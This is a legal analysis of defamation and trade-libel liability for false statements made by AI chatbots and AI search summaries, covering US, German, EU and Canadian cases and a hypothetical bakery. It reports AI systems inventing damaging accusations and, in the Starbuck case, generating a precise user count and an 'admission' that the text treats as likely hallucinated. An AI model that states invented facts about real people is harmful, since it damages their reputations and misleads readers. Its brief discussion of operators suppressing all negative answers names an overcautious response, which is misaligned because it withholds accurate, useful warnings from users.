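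Judge Cason instead asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the answer. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* recounts that Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up and had seen OpenAI's repeated warnings about it. The model's training data ended before the foundation sued, and Riehl had a copy of the real complaint. The judge concluded that a reader like Riehl would not have believed the answer without checking it.

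Few people who ask about a contractor have court papers to compare with the answer, so Quinn Emanuel describes the grounds for OpenAI's win as narrow. Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on*, suggests that the assumption that users are sceptical may become harder to sustain. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends the ruling because it encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors. But Goldman points out that if a warning is enough to defeat a claim, this kind of litigation is over, since any developer can add one.

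Volokh had argued against giving disclaimers so much weight in *Large Libel Models?*, a 2023 article that much of the later debate builds on. A newspaper that prints a damaging rumour can be liable even if it labels the story a rumour, and AI companies promote their products as useful sources of information.

Google has also made the disclaimer argument about AI Overviews, in defending a case brought by James Keene, an author whose work as an FBI operative inspired the television series *Black Bird*. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The series is about his attempt to get a confession from Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer who is serving a life sentence, so the Overviews may have conflated the two men.

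In January 2026 Google told the Illinois federal court that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from believing that an Overview conveyed facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case go ahead in September. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the two sides disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all, and that he couldn't settle this at that stage. The same dispute could arise in Wolf River Electric's case, where readers allegedly had to click to see Google's disclaimer.

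A statement must also be false in substance, so small errors don't count if the gist is true. This may become an issue in Keene's case, because his amended complaint of 14 October 2026 adds newer Overviews. One from June again said he had received a life sentence, one from July called him a "successful drug/gun dealer", and one from September called him a former "kingpin". Keene went to prison for dealing drugs, but he denies ever selling guns or being a kingpin. A jury might find that the life sentence changes the gist of his story but that "kingpin" does not. By the same test, reporting Tern Street Bakery's $500 fine as $600 would not be false in substance, but reporting a $50 fine as $50,000 probably would be.

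### Who read it?

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, has sued two AI companies. He first sued Meta, whose chatbot had falsely described him as taking part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser. Because the case ended in a settlement, it set no legal precedent.

He sued Google that October over 22 statements that he says its AI produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google did not argue that any of the statements were true, but it asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied that request on 24 July 2026.

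Google's main objection was that Starbuck had not identified who read the statements or in what circumstances. If he were the only person who had seen them, Google would not have published them to anyone else and his claim would fail. Brittain (2025) reports that Google also accused him of deliberately misusing its tools to make them hallucinate.

Starbuck replied that his children and colleagues had received the statements, and that two people had approached him in 2025 about answers they had received from Google's AI. He also alleged that the AI had generated an admission that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) accepted this figure for the purposes of the motion. She considered it possible that Google's AI tracks its users, had counted them correctly and had given the number without improper manipulation by Starbuck. She inferred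 that at least some of the 2.8 million had received the 22 statements.

The number is probably a hallucination. Chatbots don't normally have access to records of other people's conversations, and a language model can easily produce a precise figure without any data to support it. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe the same AI that, by his own account, routinely made false claims about him.

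The judge could still rely on the figure because the court was only deciding whether to dismiss the case. At that stage, a Delaware court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win. Federal courts apply a stricter test, which requires the claim to be plausible. Adams acknowledged that Starbuck might find it hard to prove that anyone else received the statements. Starbuck's lawyer conceded at the hearing that his side would probably have to name the two people who approached Starbuck so that Google could question them.

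Google also assumed, for this motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory, so Adams didn't rule on that question. Surviving the motion to dismiss doesn't show that Starbuck is likely to win. Walters survived one too, then lost when the court looked at the evidence.

OpenAI made the broader argument in the Walters case that ChatGPT's answers to its users don't count as publication. None of Judge Cason's three grounds relied on this argument. Such a rule would be strange, because a company that sent the same sentence to the same person by letter would clearly have published it.

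Tern Street Bakery's main difficulty with publication is proving it. A screenshot of the owner's own chat about her bakery shows what the chatbot can produce, but not that a customer read it. She needs a witness like the parent who asked about nuts. Wolf River's former customers are valuable witnesses for the same reason.

### Was it about the plaintiff?

A reasonable reader must understand the defendant's statement to be about the plaintiff. This is usually obvious when the user typed the plaintiff's name. It is less clear when the chatbot conflates the plaintiff with someone else, because the underlying facts are true of that other person.

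Jeffery Battle, a veteran who runs an aerospace business, sued Microsoft in 2023 because its search engine Bing had combined information about him with information about Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty in a terrorism case. If an answer joins two people's histories in this way, the developer has a weak defence in arguing that each fact was true of one of them, because a reader would think the businessman had been convicted. The defence is stronger if the answer separates the two people or warns that they share a name.

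The court never decided the question, because in October 2024 the judge sent the case to private arbitration under Microsoft's terms of service, which Battle had accepted. A person who uses a company's products may therefore have agreed to terms that affect their claim against it, even if its chatbot made the false statement to somebody else.

### How careless was the company?

The fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. A private person or business usually has to show negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. A public figure has to show actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, actual malice doesn't require spite. The Supreme Court created this rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964 to protect criticism of public officials, and later extended it to other public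 figures.

Developers have good reason to argue that a plaintiff is famous. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) begins its statement of facts by claiming that Walters is a nationally known public figure. Judge Cason agreed that he was a public figure, at least on the subject of gun rights. Walters's radio programme reached 1.2 million people in each 15-minute segment.

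The judge also found that Walters had failed to show even negligence. She asked what a reasonable publisher with the usual skills of the profession would have done. Walters had no evidence of this, and he didn't challenge OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in its efforts to reduce hallucinations. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all when it knew that ChatGPT made things up. The judge replied that this would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence.

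Her reply is convincing but incomplete. A newspaper also knows that it will make some mistakes, and nobody thinks that printing one is negligent in itself. But Goldman notes that it is difficult to compare OpenAI to its industry, because the company is so dominant that it more or less sets the standard itself. A better-prepared plaintiff could also bring different evidence today. Artificial Analysis found large gaps between models in how often they guess, which suggests that some developers could make their models considerably more cautious.

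Actual malice is harder to prove, because a plaintiff must show what particular people knew, and no one at the company wrote or read the language model's output. In Starbuck's case, Adams explained that Starbuck would eventually have to prove this state of mind in the people at Google responsible for the publication.

The most promising evidence is a complaint that the company ignored. Starbuck says he told Google about false statements several times:

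| Date | What Starbuck says happened |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | He posted on X about Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, and a Google employee contacted him |
| February 2024 | He posted again, and the employee wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned |
| 31 July and 12 August 2025 | He sent letters, which Google's legal department received |
| 14 August 2025 | Google's AI produced the first of the 22 statements in the lawsuit |

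The two posts on X concerned earlier statements that aren't part of this lawsuit. For example, Bard had allegedly linked Starbuck to the white supremacist Richard Spencer, according to Claims Journal (2026). The 2025 letters are more important, but neither side gave them to the court. Adams thought it possible that they had identified the same accusations that Google's AI later repeated, and that the right people had read them and done nothing. If the letters turn out to be about other matters, Starbuck's argument will be much weaker, because knowing that a chatbot has made one false claim about someone doesn't mean knowing that it will make another.

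Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered" bias against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams let this allegation stand too, because she couldn't rule out that the AI had examined its own design and reported it accurately. Language models can't normally do that, so the admission is weak evidence, though it may help Starbuck's lawyers get access to Google's internal records.

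Keene also has to prove actual malice, and he too bases his case on notice. He says he complained to Google on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June, that the company privately apologised, and that false Overviews continued to appear until late September 2026. If he can prove this, Google will find it harder to deny that it knew of the problem. Walters, by contrast, never asked OpenAI to correct anything.

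### What did it cost?

Judge Cason's last reason for ruling against Walters was that he had suffered no damage. Walters admitted this under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers and said he wasn't seeking compensation for any actual loss. Georgia law also denies punitive damages to a plaintiff who hasn't first asked for a correction or retraction.

That left presumed damages. Many states treat some accusations, such as that someone committed a crime, as so harmful that a plaintiff needn't prove a loss. Walters relied on this rule, but the judge held that his admission had rebutted the presumption.

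Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, doesn't presume damages. Google argued that Tennessee law applied and that Starbuck hadn't described any real harm to his reputation. Adams found that he didn't need to describe such harm, because Tennessee law also allows damages for emotional distress. Starbuck says that he fears an attack on himself or his family, and that the FBI is investigating death threats against him. Adams didn't have to choose between the two states' laws, because his claim survived under either.

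As a company, Tern Street Bakery can't claim emotional distress, so it would have to prove lost business or persuade a court to presume a loss. A 1985 Supreme Court case may help it. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-reporting agency, told five subscribers that Greenmoss Builders, a Vermont construction company, had filed for bankruptcy. A former Greenmoss employee had actually filed, and a 17-year-old whom the agency paid to read court papers had mistaken the employee's filing for the company's.

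A jury awarded Greenmoss $50,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages. The Supreme Court let the award stand without proof of actual malice because the report was not about a matter of public concern. A chatbot that tells one supplier that the bakery is bankrupt, when a different bakery is, makes much the same mistake in a similar setting. A false claim about hidden allergens is less likely to fall under this rule, since food safety matters to the public. If a court treated that claim as a matter of public concern, the bakery would have to prove actual malice to get presumed or punitive damages, and otherwise could recover only for harm it could prove.

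The sums plaintiffs ask for are a poor guide to what a court would award. In the amended complaint, Keene asks for at least $2.5 million in one place and "$250.000.000" in another, with full stops where the commas should be. Wolf River Electric's case is the main pending test of what a private business can recover when it can identify the customers it lost.

### Does Section 230 protect text that a chatbot writes?

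A plaintiff who could prove all of this would still lose if Section 230 applied. This part of a 1996 law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a customer posts a false review of the bakery, the bakery can sue the customer but usually not the review site. The protection does not cover information that the service itself created or developed, even in part.

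Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models?* that this exception covers chatbots because the model composes the sentences itself. He and Jane Bambauer, another law professor, discuss in *Can AI Libel You?* why Section 230 doesn't protect Google against Starbuck. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the provision, have also said that it doesn't cover AI-generated text. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar remark during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing about YouTube, though such remarks aren't binding.

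Jess Miers, then a lawyer for the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, took the other side in a 2023 Techdirt article. She argued that a chatbot produces nothing until a user types a prompt, and that its output derives from text other people wrote. Search engines also use algorithms to select and arrange other people's words, and courts have protected them for doing so.

One of those search cases looks a lot like conflation. A Google result showed the words "indecency with a child" just before Colin O'Kroley's name, separated by an ellipsis. The source page listed several court cases, and the phrase came from an unrelated case listed just before his. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because it had only shortened and displayed text from someone else's website.

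The comparison helps Miers less than it first seems to, because every word in O'Kroley's search result came from the page, while in the Munich publishers' case no source contained the claim that the shop was tied to two other companies. According to Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?*, the Utah plaintiff in *Murray v. Alphabet* likewise alleges that accusations of sex crimes against him appeared only in the AI Overview and that Google's system composed them. If he is right, Google cannot attribute the accusations to another author.

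Miers's argument is stronger when a chatbot repeats a false claim from a web page almost word for word. An answer that misstates a real source falls between repetition and invention. Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley argued in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that the outcome will depend on the technical details of how each system produces text. The two newest cases on Volokh's list may test this, because the plaintiffs allege that an AI mischaracterised its source material rather than invented a claim outright.

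The main defamation rulings so far don't settle whether Section 230 gives chatbot makers immunity. Judge Cason didn't need Section 230 to rule for OpenAI, and Google's motion against Starbuck relied only on publication, actual malice and damages. A company with a strong claim to immunity would normally raise it early, since it could end the case before the expensive exchange of evidence. Google didn't, which suggests that its lawyers didn't expect the argument to succeed, although they may have had other reasons.

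### Treating a false answer as a design failure

When no human wrote or checked a false sentence, it is awkward to ask what a journalist or editor should have done. Some lawyers would instead ask whether the company designed its system with reasonable care. Musser, Wang and Karr (2024) proposed this to the Georgia court in the Walters case in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, which supported neither side. They borrowed principles from product liability, the law on defective goods, and wanted the court to ask which design decision could have prevented the false output. They also opposed giving developers immunity, as the title of Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* indicates.

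Volokh discusses a similar idea in a 2023 article, using the example of damaging quotations that chatbots sometimes invent and attribute to real newspapers. A developer could have its software check whether a quotation exists before showing it to the user, and a jury could find that leaving out this check was negligent.

Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for this kind of reasoning in 1947. It treats a defendant as negligent if

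*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of that harm. In the earlier example, the invented fine cost the bakery $1,500 a year and a better check on accusations would cost the operator $400. If the check caught every such error, skipping it would be negligent. If it caught only a quarter of them, it would prevent $375 of harm, and the operator could reasonably do without it. A plaintiff therefore needs evidence of how well a proposed safeguard works, and not just that someone has thought of it.

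The formula also offers a way to address Goldman's worry about an industry setting its own standard. In a 1932 case, Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most other tugs had none either, but Hand wrote that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

Plaintiffs are already using product liability against chatbot makers, but for different injuries. The National Law Review describes a group of California cases in which users or their families blame ChatGPT for psychological harm. In a 2025 case about the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, a Florida federal judge let claims against Character Technologies go ahead to the extent that they concerned its app's design and not the ideas its chatbots expressed.

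That distinction is a problem for the bakery, because a false sentence about a fine is expression. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that a plaintiff who persuades a court to treat a chatbot as a product can rely on a well-developed and demanding body of law. But product liability mainly covers physical injury and damaged property, so a business that has lost only sales usually can't use it. The Supreme Court has also barred states from imposing defamation liability without fault, and a court would be unlikely to let plaintiffs avoid that rule by calling the same claim a product defect. Evidence about the chatbot's design is more likely to help the bakery prove negligence in a defamation case than to support a separate claim.

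### When the error doesn't hurt anyone's reputation

Most false descriptions are not defamatory. If a chatbot wrongly tells people that Tern Street Bakery is closed on Saturdays, they may buy their bread elsewhere, but they won't think less of the bakery.

Businesses can also sue in such cases for trade libel, or injurious falsehood. It covers false statements that cause a business financial loss, including statements about its products, and doesn't require harm to reputation. In the standard example, an English case from 1892, a newspaper wrote that a firm of engineers and boilermakers had ceased to exist, and the firm recovered damages because its trade fell after the article. An Overview contained the same kind of mistake, a false announcement that Anna Mae's Bakery was closing.

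Trade libel is harder to prove than defamation in two respects. In most states negligence isn't enough, so even a small private business has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. An operator that has never heard of Tern Street Bakery, for example, is unlikely to know that its chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for it. The business must also prove a financial loss, usually by naming the customers it lost. Some courts accept a general fall in sales if the statement reached too many people to trace, but the business then has to rule out other causes.

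False-advertising law fits even less well. The federal Lanham Act lets a business sue over false statements about its goods or services without proving that the defendant knew they were false. But the Act covers only commercial advertising or promotion, and a chatbot's answer about opening hours doesn't promote anything for its maker. The Act might apply if a retailer that sells its own bread ran a shopping assistant that falsely told customers Tern Street's bread contained additives.

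A business may have a better claim against someone who plants falsehoods for search engines or chatbots to find. *Court allows TM and false advertising claims against toxic backlink SEO disparagement* (Tushnet, 2026) describes a ruling that let false-advertising claims proceed over a campaign that used damaging web links to harm companies. The case didn't involve a chatbot, but a rival who published fake warnings about Tern Street Bakery to influence AI answers would be doing something similar.

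### What Tern Street Bakery could sue over

The bakery's prospects depend heavily on which false answer the chatbot gives:

| False answer | Defamation | Trade libel |
|---|---|---|
| The city fined it for leaving nuts off its labels | Possible, if it can prove negligence and a loss | Possible, but harder to prove |
| It filed for bankruptcy | Possible, and a court might presume the loss | Possible, but harder to prove |
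| It has closed for good | Unlikely, because closing isn't disgraceful | Possible, if the operator knew and sales fell |
| It is closed on Saturdays | No | The same, but with losses that are harder to trace |
| It gives students 15% off | No | Very unlikely, since the claim attracts customers |

The parent who asked about nuts would read the invented fine as a fact, and OpenAI's argument about Riehl wouldn't apply unless she had similar reasons to doubt it. The operator has published a statement about the bakery, because the answer names the bakery and went to someone other than its owner. The bakery is almost certainly a private plaintiff, so it would need to prove only negligence to recover its actual losses. It would probably have to pay an expert to explain what the operator should have done differently, because Walters had no expert and lost on that point.

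If the parent had asked "Why did the city fine Tern Street Bakery?", the operator could also argue that she already believed the bakery had been fined, so the chatbot might not have caused her to go elsewhere. The bakery would have to show that she would not have done so without the invented details.

Even a strong case may not be worth bringing, because the bakery's losses from the false claim over a year would pay for only a few hours of a lawyer's time, and in most US cases each side pays its own legal fees whoever wins. A letter to the operator is much cheaper. If the chatbot repeats the accusation after the operator has read the letter, the bakery will have some evidence that the operator knew it was false. The bakery would need such evidence for punitive damages over the alleged fine and for almost any trade libel claim.

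## How have courts outside the United States ruled?

German judges have written some of the most detailed rulings on AI-generated falsehoods outside the United States, but they disagree about who is responsible for the text. The two Munich publishers sent Google a letter of complaint on 2 February 2026, and less than four months later they won an interim injunction, a temporary court order to stop doing something. They didn't have to prove that anyone at Google had been careless or that they had lost customers.

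### What Google did with the complaint

The publishers' lawyers also emailed the letter. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, so they submitted the complaint again. On 10 February a search still produced a similar Overview. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

At some point the search began to produce different Overviews, including the one with a warning not to confuse the publisher with another company. Google argued that this resolved the dispute, because machine learning had revised the text and the old version was gone. The judges disagreed because Google had not promised to pay a penalty if the claims came back, and nothing reliably prevented its system from generating them again.

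### Whose statement is an AI Overview?

German law treats people who make a harmful statement differently from those who only help to spread someone else's. A newspaper is responsible for its own articles from the moment it prints them. A company that makes other people's pages easier to find usually has to act only after someone reports a clear violation. Google argued that it was at most helping to spread others' statements, because its search engine automatically displays information from other websites.

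Munich Regional Court I held that the Overviews were Google's own statements, mainly because they contained claims that none of the linked pages made. They also answered the searcher's question directly, opening with "Yes", and arranged the material under new headings, such as the signs of the supposed scam and advice on what to do. The judges added that Google had chosen to offer this AI and that only Google could influence how it worked. The Hamm court reasoned similarly about the clinic's chatbot.

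They also reasoned that if Google were not responsible for the claim, nobody would be. The publishers could not have sued the law firm whose article topped the list of sources, because the firm had never mentioned them.

### Why the older search-engine rules didn't help

Google relied on two decisions of the Federal Court of Justice. In the 2013 case, a businessman and his company objected that Google's autocomplete added "Scientology" and "fraud" to his name. The court held that the suggestions were Google's own, but that Google had to act only once it knew of a violation. In 2018 the same court decided that a search engine doesn't have to check pages before listing them, and has to act only when someone reports a violation that is obvious at first glance. The court reasoned that nobody could check the whole web, and that people couldn't use the web without search engines.

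The Munich judges thought this reasoning didn't fit AI Overviews. A search engine can't easily find out whether someone else's page is true, but Google can compare an Overview with its source pages without contacting anyone. People also don't need Overviews to search the web. Google claimed at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence. Overviews also differ from autocomplete because they answer questions rather than suggest them.

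Comparing the text with its sources would have exposed the invented ties to other companies and the "Premium Gold" claim, but it would not catch a false claim that an Overview copied accurately from a web page. The judges' argument is therefore strongest for errors like those in this case.

The judges also considered a milder rule, under which Google would have to check an Overview only after a complaint. They refused to limit this duty to obvious violations, since Google could compare the Overview with its sources itself. The publishers would have won under this rule too, because they had complained by email and through the form, and Google had still not made the comparison. An appeal court could therefore uphold the injunction without agreeing that Google is liable from the moment an error appears. The law firm Grünecker suggests in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that this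 duty to check after a complaint may matter more to search companies than the question of who wrote the text.

Google couldn't rely on the EU's Digital Services Act either, which protects companies that host other people's content as long as they don't know it is illegal. The court held that Google was not merely hosting the Overviews. Even if the protection had applied, it wouldn't have blocked an injunction, because the Act lets national courts order a protected company to end a violation.

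Google also argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges compared an Overview to the front page of a newspaper. German courts hold publishers responsible for a front-page claim that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The judges added that Overviews would be much less useful if everyone thought them unreliable and had to check every link.

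Judge Cason gave OpenAI's warnings far more weight in the Walters case, but the journalist there had unusual reasons to doubt ChatGPT. Google's warning is easier to miss. TCI Law describes it as a line of small grey text at the end of the Overview, and notes that it is unclear from the judgment whether the warning was there in January. The firm suggests a prominent warning at the start instead, but no German court has decided whether that would be enough.

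### Opinions, customer reviews and two failed claims

The publishers asked the court to ban ten claims about the parent company and nine about its subsidiary. The court banned all but two in each list and made Google pay 80% of the court fees.

The court treated some of the banned claims as opinions, including the one that the publishers were known for dubious business practices. German law protects even harsh and poorly argued opinions, but the judges gave little weight to this one. They described it as the result of an algorithm rather than anyone's conviction, and found that it was based on false links to other companies.

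German law requires anyone who makes a factual claim that damages a reputation to prove it. Google therefore had to prove that the publishers ignored letters, demanded payment twice and withheld digital content. It had only reviews by unknown customers, which the court didn't accept as proof. Some of those customers may have been telling the truth, so the injunction may also stop Google from repeating accurate complaints as facts.

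One of the failed claims concerned a debt-collection agency that the publishers supposedly worked with. The judges thought that using such an agency wasn't very damaging, so this time the publishers had to prove they hadn't worked with it, but their sworn statement didn't mention it.

The publishers also wanted the judges to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The judges replied that neither Overview contained this claim and that readers could only have inferred it. That is puzzling, because the first Overview, as LG München I reproduces it, ends by warning of a known scheme of this kind in almost the same words. The judges may have thought the warning described the scheme, not the publishers, but they didn't explain.

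### The appeal

Google told the technology news site The Decoder on 11 June that it was reviewing the decision, which was not yet final. The company added that Overviews are designed to reflect what is already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). That does not address the court's main finding that some of the claims were not on the linked pages.

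A day later Google announced that it would appeal. A spokesperson told Reuters that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way Overviews work, as Foo (2026) reports in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false claims*. No appeal decision was publicly known in early December 2026. The appeal would end at a higher regional court, because Germany's Federal Court of Justice doesn't hear appeals about interim injunctions. That court could settle the question for the whole country only if an ordinary lawsuit reached it.

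### A Berlin court sees the same feature differently

On 1 June, four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected a perfume company's case over AI-generated search answers. The published text of LG Berlin II (2026) does not name the defendant, but describes a search engine company in Dublin whose features match Google's. When users asked for "scent twins" of well-known perfumes, the search engine's AI Overviews and chatbot-like AI Mode listed cheaper imitations, with links to their sellers. The perfume company argued that this infringed its trademarks and was unfair competition.

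The two courts described the same product in very different terms:

| Question | Munich | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| What do users think they are reading? | A complete answer from Google | A summary of other people's pages |
| Who or what determines the content? | Google's AI and algorithms | What other people have published |
| What difference do the links make? | They don't remove Google's responsibility | They help to show that the content isn't Google's own |

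The outcomes are easier to reconcile than the reasoning. A company infringes an EU trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, so the Berlin judges asked whether users would connect Google's search service with the perfumes. They did not decide who is liable for a false claim, and their ruling didn't depend on whether the lists of imitations were accurate.

The Berlin judges' view that the content depends entirely on what others have published doesn't fit the Munich facts, where no linked page connected the publishers with the other companies. However, the Berlin judges also thought that users would regard an Overview as a summary even if it didn't refer to its sources, and Google could use that point in its Munich appeal. Neither court cited a survey of what users believe, although one could help answer that question.

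### Grok and the campaign group

In September 2025, a Hamburg court had already held Elon Musk's company xAI responsible for a false claim by its chatbot, Grok. On 6 August 2025, Grok had replied to a German user on the social network X with a list of organisations that supposedly relied heavily on government funding. The list included Campact, a German association that organises political campaigns, and attributed a high share of its money to the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

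In LG Hamburg (2025), the court issued an interim injunction on 23 September without a hearing, partly because the post was still online after seven weeks. It found the claim damaging in its context, so xAI had to show that the claim was true. xAI had a chance to respond but submitted nothing on this point.

The judges dealt only briefly with the fact that an AI had written the post, and saw no reason to think that users of X would discount it on that account. They noted that Grok described its answers as based on facts, which would lead users to trust them more. They also found that xAI, which ran the Grok account, had made the statements its own by presenting them there.

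The false claim didn't accuse the group of wrongdoing, since there is nothing wrong with receiving public money, but it could still harm a campaign group that wants people to see it as independent. Nobody argued that Grok was right, so the case is weaker evidence than the Munich ruling of how courts will treat a company that defends itself.

Campact also had an easier task than most third parties. Grok posted the claim publicly, so Campact didn't have to find out who had read it, as Starbuck may have to in Delaware. The post also helped establish that a German court could hear a case against a foreign company. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* explains that the judges relied on the post's German text and audience, not merely on Grok's availability in Germany.

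An earlier case came closer to the bakery's situation, although it didn't involve a chatbot. In February 2024 a court in Kiel ruled against the operator of a website that publishes information about companies. The operator's software had matched an official notice to the wrong firm, so the site falsely reported that the authorities were about to delete a solvent business from the register for lack of assets. The court held the operator directly responsible because it had chosen to publish such information automatically. If a chatbot mixed up Tern Street Bakery with another bakery and told a German user it was bankrupt, the bakery's lawyer would probably cite this case.

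### An order to stop, but no compensation

The Munich publishers and Campact won injunctions rather than damages. To get an injunction in Germany, a business has to show that a statement unlawfully harms its rights and that there is a risk it will be repeated. It doesn't have to show that the defendant was careless, because an injunction isn't a punishment for the first statement. To get damages, a business generally has to show at least negligence and a loss caused by the statement.

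If the Munich publishers sued for damages over the Overview of 20 January, Google could reply that it had taken reasonable care and did not know about the error. That defence would be harder to make for the similar Overview of 10 February, because Google had received the complaint eight days earlier. The publishers would still need evidence of lost sales, such as the cancelled contracts that Wolf River Electric collected.

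Whether Google took enough care would matter if the publishers accused it of breaking the injunction, because German courts impose fines for violations only if the company was at fault. The court threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, which would go to the state, not the publishers. Slightly rewording the claims would not protect Google, since German injunctions also cover statements that are essentially the same.

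If a court later finds that the publishers' interim injunction was unjustified from the start, they must compensate Google for the cost of complying, even if they acted in good faith.

German law also makes it easier than US law for businesses to win compensation for some false descriptions. If a chatbot falsely said that Tern Street Bakery had closed for good, a US court would probably require proof that the operator knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Section 824 of the German Civil Code allows compensation for false factual claims that threaten a business's earnings if the speaker should have known they were false. Under that section, the bakery could rely on negligence, though it would still have to prove its losses.

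### Could strict liability suppress true warnings?

The Munich court's main approach holds Google responsible for an Overview as soon as it appears, however careful Google was. TCI Law accepts that the AI falls within Google's responsibility but asks how the company is supposed to prevent errors that nobody has reported. The safest method would be to stop the AI from writing anything negative about people or companies, but TCI Law points out that a user who asked whether a suspicious email was a fraud would then get no help.

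Grünecker likewise warns of overly cautious moderation. It also argues that search engines have always selected and arranged information automatically, and questions whether a company should be considered the author of the result because it is written in sentences. That is a reasonable objection to part of the Munich judgment, but it doesn't address the claims that didn't appear in any source.

Liability for false warnings could lead an operator to remove accurate ones too. Suppose AI Overviews give 100 warnings about businesses, and 95 are right. The correct warnings save readers €500 each, or €47,500 in total. The five false ones cost honest businesses €3,000 each, or €15,000 in total. The warnings do more good than harm, but if the operator must pay for all the harm and earns nothing from the readers' savings, it does better by removing all 100.

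The operator may do better by checking its warnings. If a €5,000 check removed four of the five false warnings and none of the correct ones, it would save €12,000 in liability. An operator that wanted to keep its users would then have a reason to buy the check and keep warning them. Whether strict liability leads to better answers or no answers depends on how well such checks work, and neither law firm offers data on that.

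The later Munich Overview distinguished the publisher from the dubious company, which was more useful to readers than the false accusation or no answer. This is only one example, and the judgment doesn't explain how the change happened.

### Why the EU's new product rules leave out lost reputation

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which each member country has to write into its own law, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent.

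A business that has lost customers to a chatbot's error can't claim under the directive, because only human beings can. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. According to its preamble, purely financial loss doesn't by itself give rise to a claim. If Tern Street Bakery were in Germany and lost €1,500 in sales because of an invented fine, it couldn't recover the money under the directive.

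A person falsely accused by a chatbot might try to claim for diagnosed depression, but even that is uncertain because the preamble says that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view under the old rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A court could distinguish a chatbot from a newspaper, but the reader had at least suffered a physical injury, unlike a bakery that loses sales.

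The new rules don't replace national law on false statements, so legal claims like the Munich publishers' remain possible. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in lawsuits over AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### A cancelled concert in Canada

The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026 for at least $1.5 million. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* reports his allegation that an AI Overview falsely described him as being on the national sex offender registry and having convictions for sexual assault, internet luring of a child and assault causing bodily harm. He learned of it in December 2025, when the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community in Nova Scotia, confronted him with the summary and cancelled his concert. The First Nation later apologised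 publicly.

MacIsaac alleges that the design of Overviews was defective and that Google knew or should have known they could be false. He also argues that Google shouldn't owe less for its software's words than for a human spokesperson's. He says Google never admitted responsibility, apologised or contacted him.

Google had not filed a response when Search Engine Journal reported on the lawsuit, and no court had tested the claims. In December 2025, a Google spokesperson had told reporters that Overviews change frequently and that the company uses cases of misread web content to improve them. The false summary no longer appears.

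MacIsaac's case is easier to make under Canadian law than it would be under US law. A plaintiff in Canada has to show that the words referred to the plaintiff, would lower an ordinary person's opinion of the plaintiff and reached at least one other person. The court then presumes that the words were false and caused harm, and the defendant has to prove a defence, such as truth. MacIsaac can also point to readers who acted on the Overview, which most victims of chatbot errors can't do.

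Google may argue that it only pointed to other people's information. The Supreme Court of Canada held in 2011 that linking to a defamatory page doesn't by itself publish what the page contains. That ruling would protect an ordinary list of links, but it would help Google less with an Overview, which displays a damaging sentence directly to the reader.

### Ireland, Australia and China

Dave Fanning's lawsuit in Ireland concerns an automated news page, not a chatbot's answer. According to the Irish Times' *RTÉ's Dave Fanning initiates defamation case after his photo appeared in article* (2024), an MSN article about a man's trial wrongly carried Fanning's photograph in October 2023, and the court acquitted the man. Fanning's lawyer told the High Court that a program for collecting news stories may have malfunctioned and added the picture, according to RTÉ, the broadcaster he works for.

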